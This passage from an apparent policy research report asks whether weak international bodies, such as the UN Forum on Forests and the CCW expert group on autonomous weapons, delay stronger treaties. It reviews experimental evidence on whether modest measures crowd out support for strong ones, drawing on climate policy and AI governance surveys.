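An expert group was supposed to prepare for that moment by working out what a legal framework might contain, but governments did not finalise its terms of reference until mid-2003, more than halfway through the five years. The group then reported that a treaty and a voluntary arrangement would need much the same elements. A treaty would add a legal duty to report on forests and would send a stronger signal that they mattered.

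Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005) records opening statements that come close to pre-emption, in which opponents of a treaty proposed improving the weak Forum instead of creating a strong body. Brazil rejected a treaty, numerical targets and a voluntary code, and said a future arrangement should centre on a stronger Forum. Nigeria and the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization also opposed a treaty and asked for a stronger Forum.

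But they did not argue that the Forum was already doing the job. Nigeria complained that it had failed to deliver on finance and technology, and the United States said it had failed to put forests high on the political agenda. Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms* describes how Brazil and India based their case on sovereignty, arguing that forests were national assets and that a binding agreement would intrude on them. A government that will not accept even a voluntary code hardly needs the Forum as an excuse to refuse a treaty, and Brazil had reason to object with or without the Forum, because the Amazon region makes up about 60 percent of the country.

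The European Union gave up its firm position near the end of the session, and the Luxembourg EU Presidency (2005) blamed opposition from Brazil, India and the United States. The treaty question then went through these stages.

| Year | What governments decided |
|---|---|
| 2000 | To consider a legal framework within five years |
| 2005 | To pass an unfinished text to the next session |
| 2006 | To negotiate a non-binding instrument and consider a treaty, among other options, in 2015 |
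| 2007 | To adopt the non-binding instrument |
| 2015 | To extend the arrangement to 2030, with a final review then |

Each new deadline was further away than the last: five years in 2000, nine in 2006 and fifteen in 2015. These extensions are probably the main way the Forum contributed to the absence of a treaty. Opponents could offer a later date when they would otherwise have had to refuse a treaty, and supporters with no better prospect accepted. In the annex to ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006), Canada was still proposing a convention, while Brazil proposed a voluntary "understanding" within the Forum's mandate. Brazil's text described the Forum and its partner agencies as the key international mechanisms for sustainable forest management.

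Postponement did not clearly weaken support for a treaty, which would have been the effect that mattered most. In 2000, China negotiated as part of the bloc that objected to the word "develop", but in 2005 it backed a treaty. Argentina also preferred one. Russia moved the other way, siding with Canada in 2000 but asking for a stronger arrangement in 2005. So few countries are on record that a trend is hard to see.

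The Forum also did little to reassure the people most likely to complain. In a UN press release that Scoop published as *UN Adopts New International Agreement To Protect World’s Forests*, the chair called the 2007 instrument an "outstanding achievement", which is the kind of display Dimitrov describes. But AFP reported that Greenpeace had already called for the Forum to be dissolved and wanted forests moved to the biodiversity convention, which is legally binding. The conservation group WWF instead thought the long quarrel over a treaty was harming the Forum by distracting it from goals that governments had already agreed. The general public may be easier to reassure than campaigners, but only if they have heard of the Forum.

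In 2011 European ministers opened negotiations on a binding forest agreement for Europe. Neither Brazil nor the United States had a veto, and the UN Forum did not block the talks, but they ended in 2013 without a treaty. A forest treaty was evidently hard to conclude even among governments that had spent years asking others for one.

The Forum therefore seems to be more a result of the failed treaty talks than the cause of later failures. It may have made it easier for governments to postpone a treaty, but nobody can show that they would have agreed to one without it.

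### The Commission on Sustainable Development

The UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which hosted the forest talks of the 1990s, is another of Dimitrov's cases. Governments created it in 1992 to follow up on the promises they had made at Rio. Its 53 member states reviewed progress every year and could recommend action but not require it. In 2000 Canada's delegate called the forest process the Commission's most significant accomplishment, and the main result of that process was another body without binding powers.

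The Commission's sessions in 2007 and 2011 ended without agreed results. In 2013 governments abolished it and replaced it with the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, which receives voluntary reports and also cannot bind anyone. If the Commission had been blocking something stronger, abolishing it should have made room for a stronger replacement. The case suggests that members wanted a weak body and would have chosen one with or without a predecessor.

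### Copenhagen, and then Paris

The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 was an agreement rather than an organisation, but Dimitrov uses "hollow agreement" and "empty institution" as synonyms. According to Dimitrov, states had decided before the conference that it would produce no binding obligations. A small group of leaders wrote a short political text, several countries objected, and the conference took note of it without adopting it. He thinks the Accord's grand name could easily persuade a concerned citizen that governments had something in place.

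Yet much of the press and most campaigners called Copenhagen a failure at the time, so the Accord did little to hide that failure. It also had some content, including a goal of keeping warming below two degrees, an invitation for countries to submit emission pledges, and a target of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. A year later, countries included most of this in the Cancún Agreements, which Dimitrov himself describes as very substantive.

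In 2015, six years after Copenhagen, states adopted the Paris Agreement, a binding treaty that requires every member to prepare a climate plan, report on it, and submit a more ambitious one every five years. Each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Dimitrov considers the treaty's compliance provisions even weaker than Kyoto's, but he does not think Paris is clearly an empty institution, because many of the negotiating governments seriously wanted strong policy.

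If the Copenhagen Accord neutralised pressure for a real agreement, the effect did not last. Dimitrov could reply that a better treaty would have come sooner without the Accord, and nothing in the record rules that out. But the pledges countries made after Copenhagen look like an early version of the Paris method, so it is at least as easy to call the Accord a step towards Paris as to call it a substitute for Paris.

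Dimitrov's own assessment of the Paris Agreement raises another problem for the theory. He says that governments such as Saudi Arabia's or Russia's could still use the treaty as an excuse for weak policies at home. The same agreement can then be a real commitment for one member and an excuse for another, much as the Forum on Forests meant different things to Canada and the United States. Whether an agreement is empty then depends on how each government uses it, and almost any compromise will look partly empty to someone.

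The climate talks later produced a treaty and the forest talks did not, possibly because the Copenhagen Accord left the 1992 UN climate convention in place. The convention had its own secretariat, yearly conferences and authority to negotiate further agreements, so negotiators could treat the Accord as a setback and carry on. The Forum on Forests, by contrast, took over the question of a global treaty, and its members then decided when to discuss it. A weak text inside a continuing negotiation is probably less dangerous than a weak permanent body that takes over the negotiation. However, the climate talks also had far more public attention, which alone might account for the difference.

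### How to recognise an empty institution

Founders rarely say that they want an institution to fail, so outsiders need signs they can check, preferably while the charter is still a draft. The cases above suggest several such signs, though nobody has tested them on a large number of institutions.

The drafting history is the most direct sign that governments created a body to avoid stronger rules. A modest body may lack a power because nobody has proposed it yet, while an empty one lacks powers that some delegates proposed and others struck out. A removal proves little on its own, since negotiators remove things from every text. They dropped inspections from the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, and it still banned the weapons. The evidence is stronger when delegates remove a requirement that would have been easy to meet. A government may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out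 of its laboratories, but it is harder to think of one for refusing to send a short yearly report.

It also helps to know who proposed the body and what the supporters of stronger rules got in return. The United States proposed the Forum on Forests after opposing a treaty, which was a warning sign. Canada, which supported stronger rules, got a review clause, but a careful reader could have seen in February 2000 that nothing would happen if governments failed to agree at the end of the five years. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each government must submit a new climate plan every five years whether or not the others agree. Unless something follows automatically when a review ends in deadlock, a review date doesn't show that governments intend the body to grow.

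Other signs appear after the founding. Members of an empty institution can be expected to give it more tasks without more money and to ignore its requests for reports. The Forum on Forests had both problems in 2026, but so do many bodies that governments have merely neglected. The pattern also takes years to become clear.

The best evidence would be what opponents say when someone proposes a stronger body. If they reject it by saying the existing one is enough, and others accept that answer, the weak body is working as Dimitrov describes. Researchers could look for this in the talks on autonomous weapons and in 2030, when members of the Forum on Forests hold their final review. Malaysia has already recommended a framework more like those of the biodiversity and climate conventions, and the earlier opponents' replies will show whether they now cite the Forum or still rely on sovereignty.

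## The autonomous weapons talks as a test case

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014, in the longest-running international talks on any use of AI. The talks take place in a forum where a single country can block a decision. If a weak forum can pre-empt or crowd out a treaty, signs of this should be visible after twelve years.

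### The Convention and its expert group

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It is a framework convention, whose main text sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. Each of its five protocols binds only the states that accept it, and the Convention has no inspectors. In 1995, before any army had used blinding lasers, states agreed on a protocol banning them. The most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions.

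The parties to the Convention decide by consensus. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) writes that this effectively gives any state a veto and has drawn much of the blame for the Convention's failure to produce a protocol in 23 years. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war and openly favours a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The weak institution in this case is the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Any party can attend its sessions, which bring together diplomats, military lawyers and engineers. The group works by consensus and can discuss, draft and recommend rules, but it cannot adopt them. Unlike the UN Forum on Forests, it belongs to a treaty whose members can make binding law if they all agree.

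### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. In the last principle, they called the Convention an appropriate framework for dealing with the subject, so they have formally supported the forum's claim to the issue since early in the talks.

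At the 2021 review conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years, many governments asked for treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and others would agree only to more talks. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft and revised it from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

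In the report it adopted on 4 September 2026, the group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which diplomats had failed to do for years. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, the description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, but excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment.

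The report also lists measures that help states comply with the laws of war. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The report lacks specific prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, wanted bans on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and on autonomous weapons that target people. It pointed out that the first ban was left out of the final text despite wide support. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis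 for negotiating a treaty.

### What the Review Conference decided

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 November 2026 to decide what the group should do next. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported a first-day dispute over observers' rights, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Governments arrived with very different plans for the group, which 日本時事新聞 compared with the outcome:

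| Plan | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee on the subject | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

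*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker on the last night. A majority had backed Schialer's plan earlier in the week. On Friday night, supporters offered to turn the protocol into an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for the group to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

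Under the final decision, the group must recommend by consensus what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself by a fixed date, rather than just elements of one, as before. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome "an empty agreement", which is too harsh if he meant that nothing changed. But if the group deadlocks in 2028, no further step follows automatically, and Dimitrov's forest cases suggest how easily governments can then move a deadline.

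### Votes and consultations in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a single state cannot block a resolution there as it can block the talks in Geneva. Austria and other governments have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the Assembly every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members first consider disarmament resolutions.

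| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly then adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6.

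The resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one called informal consultations in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations over two days in May 2025. About a third of UN members do not belong to the Convention, so this was some governments' first chance to take part.

The 163 votes for the October 2026 resolution are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they look, and they are no evidence of support for leaving Geneva. The resolution urged the Convention's own parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without saying that the instrument must be binding. During the Review Conference, the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 65 fewer than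 voted for the resolution.

### Has the forum given opponents an excuse?

In September 2026 the Convention's parties met to prepare for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, Russia called the Convention "the best possible platform" for the talks and said that discussing the issue in other forums would be "counterproductive". In the same speech it said that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions" and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

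Russia therefore wants the subject to stay in one forum and that forum to make no rules. This is very close to pre-emption, and it matches the decoy pattern Dimitrov describes.

But Russia would almost certainly have refused a treaty anyway. Its main argument is that existing law is enough, and it could say the same if the group had never met. The United States argued similarly in November 2026 that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Neither government was likely to give way, so the excuse could only have mattered by persuading other governments not to go ahead without them.

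Some of those governments do seem to accept it. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but cautioned "against transferring these discussions to processes outside the framework of the Convention". South Korea warned that fragmented efforts would weaken the work. India, which wanted more time for deliberation, said that states must avoid "parallel" mandates and sets of rules. South Africa's position is the strongest evidence, because the country supports a treaty and helped lead the effort to move landmine negotiations outside this same Convention.

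Their stated reason is that the major military powers belong to the Convention. A government could hold that view whatever it thought of the expert group, since a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would achieve less wherever it was negotiated. But as long as the group is meeting, a government can support both a treaty and the major powers' participation without deciding which it would give up.

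### What twelve years used up

The talks have taken very little money or diplomatic time. The group met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026, and a ten-day session costs about $349,000. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. No foreign ministry had to abandon a treaty because its staff were busy in Geneva. The New York consultations and several regional conferences took place while the group was still at work, which also counts against the strong claim that the talks crowd out other efforts.

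A better argument for crowding out is that the Geneva forum absorbs pressure that could otherwise go toward a treaty. Treaty supporters won their votes in New York, then used them to ask the Geneva forum to do more, most recently in the 2026 resolution. They may have had some success. The group received its 2023 mandate about two weeks after the first vote, and the 2026 decision came three weeks after the latest one. Opponents may concede a slightly better mandate each time to keep the issue where they have a veto. The timing fits that explanation, though both decisions were due that month anyway.

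The talks have also used up time, and the delay may turn out to do the most harm. States banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them. In 2014 they could still have done the same for many autonomous weapons, but armed forces have since begun to use AI to find and attack targets, and each year more of them have something to lose from a ban. Austria told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate" would not solve the remaining problems. Panama doubted that a group repeating the same discussions was worth its cost, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days a year.

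### What the talks have produced

Support for a treaty grew while the group was meeting, whereas we would expect it to have faded if the forum had worn supporters down or reassured them. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. By the following August the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the Convention, just over half of the total, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign does the counting and has an interest in a high number, but the governments made their statements in public.

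The campaigners themselves credit the decade of talks with producing an understanding of the problem and a text to start from. Switzerland said that officials had developed "substantial expertise and capacity". The United States, which opposes a treaty, praised the description of autonomous weapons, which it said "has long eluded us". A negotiation in any forum could draw on those officials and that text, because the Convention controls neither.

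The landmine ban is a precedent for reusing a text in this way. In 1996 the Convention's parties defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. A year later, the states that negotiated a ban outside the Convention kept most of that definition but removed "primarily", a word that might have let governments claim that a mine had some other main purpose.

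Negotiators elsewhere would probably have to fix the autonomous weapons text as well. The September report contains only what Russia and the United States would accept, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Earlier versions of the chair's draft, written before the last-minute deletions, may be a better starting point, in which case much of the value of the talks lies in text that the forum failed to adopt.

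### How states left the Convention over landmines

By the mid-1990s anti-personnel mines were killing or injuring thousands of civilians a year. The Convention already had a protocol that restricted them, and in May 1996 its parties tightened it but still allowed the mines. The negotiations had clearly ended without the ban that some governments wanted.

That October, Canada hosted a meeting of 50 states that supported a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them at the end by inviting them back to sign a treaty in December 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and negotiators completed the text in Oslo in under three weeks. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but it could not insist on them because the conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote. In Ottawa that December, 122 states signed the treaty, without the United States.

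The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and requires members to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. About 160 states belong to it, but Russia, China, India and the United States never joined.

Political scientists call this kind of move forum shifting, and several things made it possible here. The sponsors invited governments that already agreed on the aim and gave them a deadline. A total ban was simple to explain, and many armies could do without the mines. An international campaign of charities and mine survivors kept public attention on the issue. Most importantly, the treaty was useful even without the major powers, because a country such as Mozambique or Cambodia benefited from clearing its own fields whatever Russia did.

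States went outside the Convention again to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the Convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a ban in 2008. The Convention's parties kept negotiating, and in 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol that would have covered the large producers. About 50 states refused it, largely because they thought it would undermine the ban they already had. Here a strong treaty blocked a weaker one, the reverse of what critics of weak first institutions fear, but the largest producers remained under no new limits.

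### Could states do the same for autonomous weapons?

No rule prevents states from negotiating an autonomous weapons treaty outside the current talks. The General Assembly can call a treaty conference or adopt a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text within a week by 154 votes to 3. A group of states could also invite others to negotiate, as Canada did for the landmine ban. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation in 2026, helped lead the cluster munitions talks.

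Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines, though. People can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs a human command may be able to attack by itself after a software update, and an outside observer could not tell. Armies also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines in 1997. And much of the benefit of a ban would depend on the states most likely to stay out, since giving up autonomous weapons does not protect a country from a neighbour that keeps them.

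The Ottawa Treaty has run into that last problem. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A treaty among willing states can still restrict exports, set a standard that embarrasses outsiders, and bind countries that have no threatening neighbour outside the treaty. Supporters mainly disagree about whether this is worth more than a slower process that includes the major powers, and they would disagree about it even without the expert group.

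The expert group does affect when states have to settle the question. States took mines and cluster munitions to talks elsewhere after a review conference had clearly failed to give them what they wanted. The 2026 conference gave treaty supporters less than they wanted but enough to keep working on. The next session is in March 2027, and a report is due in 2028. Løvold thinks that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Governments that would rather wait have a respectable reason to do so for two more years. This is the strongest evidence in this case that a weak forum can delay a stronger agreement.

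## Whether modest measures reduce support for strong ones

The autonomous weapons talks took little of anyone's time, and support for a treaty grew while they went on, so on both counts they are weak evidence for crowding out. But a study of one negotiation could easily miss the effect, because nobody can observe how much support a treaty would have had without the talks. Psychologists and political scientists have tested for the effect more directly, mostly in climate policy. They tell a random half of participants about a modest measure, then ask all of them about a stronger one.

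### Three ways to lose support

The simplest form of crowding out happens inside governments. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI may send both to a forum and have nobody left to draft a treaty. Researchers could check for this by using attendance lists, staff numbers and budgets to see whether the same people moved from the stronger project to the weaker one.

Crowding out can also happen through public opinion. Voters who see a summit on the news may feel that governments are dealing with AI and stop caring whether anything stronger follows. Randomised surveys are good at detecting this because the groups differ only in what they have been told. Polls taken before and after a real institution is founded would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because other events in the same months could also change opinion.

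Campaigners or their donors might also reduce their efforts. If so, money, staff or demands for a treaty should fall after a weak body opens, compared with a similar issue that got no such body. Almost all the experiments study the public. The few that include campaigners or officials measure their opinions, not how they spend their time.

### A nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the best-known experiments on this question in 2019. Their modest measure was a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much. It would have signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The stronger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

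In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing. The other half could also pass the nudge, either alone or with the tax. Seventy percent of the first group passed the tax, compared with 55 percent of the second.

The table shows how much support the carbon tax received in all six experiments. The last three rows compare people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first; everyone in these rows considered both policies.

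| Participants | Tax alone or first (%) | With the nudge or after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70 | 55 |
| 800 online participants, half of them given the same description of the tax as the first 201 | 72 | 63 |
| The other half, told it would raise the price of heating and transport | 46 | 38 |
| 802 online participants, half of them offered the green nudge | 45 | 26 |
| The other half, offered a nudge about pensions | 44 | 44 |
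| Online participants in a larger study of 1,208 | 61 | 43 |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76 | 59 |
| Online participants in a study of 757 | 70 | 60 |

Three of these gaps (the two among the 800 and the one in the last row) are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. The results are much firmer when taken together. The average effect in the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37.

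The pension nudge result is the most useful one for thinking about institutions. When people considered the nudge first, support for a larger Social Security programme fell from 59 to 41 percent. Support for the carbon tax did not change, so participants were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. A mild measure seems to reduce support only for stronger measures that address the same problem. This supports the suspicion that a forum that claims to cover all of AI is riskier than a network that only tests models.

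The effect also ran in one direction. People who considered the tax first were just as willing to pass the nudge afterwards.

### What made the effect disappear

Participants thought the nudge was about as effective as the tax, and the policy graduates thought it was slightly more effective, when it is actually much less effective. In the last experiment, before asking about the tax, the researchers told some people that the nudge would have a small total effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Of these people, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who had considered the nudge without this information.

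A different group learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent of them backed the carbon tax. Support for the nudge barely changed in either case. So people could know that the nudge was a mild measure and still want both it and the tax.

The researchers attribute this to people wanting to avoid a painful policy and persuading themselves that the easy one will do. The evidence for the first part, the wish to avoid pain, is weaker than for the second. Stressing the cost of the tax greatly lowered support for it, but did not increase the loss of support caused by the nudge.

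If the explanation is right, crowding out depends on overselling, and the founders of a weak institution could avoid much of it by saying plainly how little the institution can do. But they have reasons to oversell, since ministers rarely play down a summit they have just hosted, and a new secretariat has to persuade someone to fund it.

### Counting what one has already done

Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) tested whether people's own efforts reduce their support for stronger policy in the same way as a mild government policy. Japan had run a national campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Werfel asked about 12,000 people there whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions, and half of them first ticked off the energy-saving things they did at home. That half was about 13 percent less likely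 to support the tax, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

The more boxes people ticked, the larger the effect. A list with one very easy action had no effect. Werfel suggests that people felt enough progress had been made, which made the issue seem less urgent and the government's role less important. He also tested whether feeling virtuous was the cause, but the results were inconclusive.

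Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result from New Zealand. In a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy in farming, and had less effect on their support for policies to protect wildlife. The academic version, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), notes that this would matter because national policy can often cut emissions by more than households can.

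The finding that a single easy action had no effect suggests that a modest measure reduces support for stronger ones only if people see it as progress. A forum that nobody sees as progress may therefore be harmless. The risk would come from a body that reassures people but is too weak to justify their confidence. This is a guess that extends evidence about household chores to diplomacy, and people may judge their own efforts more generously than a government's.

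*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) suggests presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. Staged plans for AI governance already do this on paper, but the public may not hear about the later stages.

### Companies that regulate themselves

Voluntary promises by companies resemble a weak AI institution more closely than a household checklist does, because someone other than the voter takes the action and may want to avoid stronger measures. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes and asked participants what regulation they wanted.

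Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is awkward for designers of international bodies, who usually treat wide membership as a strength. A forum with every major AI power in it might be more reassuring than one with half of them, and so more likely to reduce demand for a treaty, even if neither can require its members to do anything.

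Some of this lost demand may be reasonable. If companies have already cut part of their pollution, a law has less left to do, so voters may want a milder one. Crowding out does harm when people overestimate what the voluntary measure achieves or don't realize that companies can drop it later.

Two other studies, published in 2019, found that companies' announcements could raise support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. The announcements may have alerted people to a problem that needs regulating. A law that only makes everyone do what leading companies already do is also less demanding than the strict rules in the other experiments, so both sets of results can be right.

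Activists may also be shrewder in practice than in a survey. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a company, activists and a government regulator. The company regulates itself to head off public rules, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. The activists know why the company is regulating itself, so its doing so doesn't reassure them.

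Real campaigners have often behaved like the ones in the model. Greenpeace wanted the UN Forum on Forests dissolved, and the campaign against autonomous weapons kept asking for a treaty through twelve years of talks. But these groups' professional staff have time to follow what a weak body does, and most of their members and donors don't, so the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues is probably better evidence about members and donors.

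### Experiments that found no effect

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments designed to detect whether considering lifestyle changes reduces support for government climate policies. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, which were mostly lifestyle changes, mostly government measures or an even mix. In the second, about 620 Australian adults rated only lifestyle changes, rated only government measures or took a science quiz. All participants then said how much they supported government climate policies and whether individual action made those policies less necessary.

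In both countries, what people had rated made no significant difference to any of the main answers. The first experiment had only about 100 people in each group, too few to settle much. The second had about 200 in each, which gave it a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in the carbon tax experiments.

But the two designs asked people to do different things. In the carbon tax experiments, participants decided whether to pass a specific tax when shown a specific alternative. Ghasemi's participants rated a series of ideas and then gave their general opinions, which are probably harder to change. Outside the experiment, Australian adults who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. This is only a correlation, but it also fits crowding out a little.

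Researchers call the effect of one behaviour on another "spillover", which can be positive or negative. Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, combined the results of many studies in which people had been encouraged to do one green thing. They measured the change, in standard deviations, in three other outcomes:

| Outcome | Average effect |
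|---|---|
| Intention to do another green thing | +0.17 |
| Actually doing it | −0.03 |
| Support for green policies | −0.01 |

A later meta-analysis of 38 studies, with 26,613 participants, found strong evidence that taking one green action does not, on average, change how much else people do. The evidence that it leaves their intentions unchanged was weak, so people may still say they will do more.

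The average of −0.01 counts against any general rule that small steps reduce support for policy. It is weaker evidence against the carbon tax experiments, since most spillover research concerns people's own actions rather than competition between a mild policy and a strong one. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. Maki and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when the two actions were similar, whereas in the carbon tax experiments the mild policy reduced support for the strong one only when both addressed the same problem. Similarity may help or hurt, depending on whether people see the first measure as a start or as a substitute.

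The effect also depends on who would pay for the stronger policy. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy. It did so only under certain conditions, including that the policy's cost would fall on individuals rather than industry. The effect reversed when people considered how their actions fitted their values. The cost of binding rules on advanced AI would fall first on a few very large companies, so voters have less reason to withdraw support from them than from a tax on heating.

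### When the first measure helps the second

Montfort et al. (2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a stronger climate law. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. People with more electric car charging stations nearby were also more willing to accept them, at least on transport. The link between past success and support was strongest among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change a pressing issue, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

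This looks like the opposite of the carbon tax result, where believing that the nudge worked seemed to make the tax less attractive. The Swiss policies had given people something they could use. For example, a driver with a charging station nearby can avoid part of a petrol tax. The American nudge was hypothetical and did not make the tax easier to live with. A first measure may therefore raise support for a second when it makes the second easier to comply with. A shared method for testing AI models could do that for companies and regulators, but a declaration of principles probably could not.

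The Swiss evidence also has weaknesses. People who like climate policy may be more likely to think it works, and cities that favour it may build more charging stations. Swiss voters also narrowly rejected the law.

### What is known about AI

Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI by telling a random half of participants about a summit, a scientific panel or a set of company promises, then asking everyone whether they would support a binding treaty. Existing surveys cover related questions.

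Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for AI rules. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first. They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these preferences were about a quarter as large.

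Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular options, including self-regulation by companies, scored above the midpoint on average. Many people seem to want AI regulated and to accept a wide range of ways to do it. A weak measure could therefore crowd out a strong one, because someone content with either a voluntary scheme or a strict law may not protest when offered the voluntary scheme. The survey cannot show whether this happens, because participants chose between complete alternatives and nobody received a weak one first.

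*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) compared support for softer and stronger AI regulation. People who trusted their government were more supportive of both, which suggests they do not see the two as competing. People who trusted AI itself tended to want less government intervention. If a weak institution made the public more confident in AI without making AI safer, it could therefore reduce support for strong rules. But these are correlations, and it is just as possible that disliking regulation makes people more willing to trust AI.

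### From survey answers to treaties

The effect does not seem to be limited to people paid 50 cents to fill in surveys, as people with experience in government show it too. In the carbon tax study, the mild measure also reduced support for the strong one among 641 policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy. In the study of company programmes, officials reacted like the voters.

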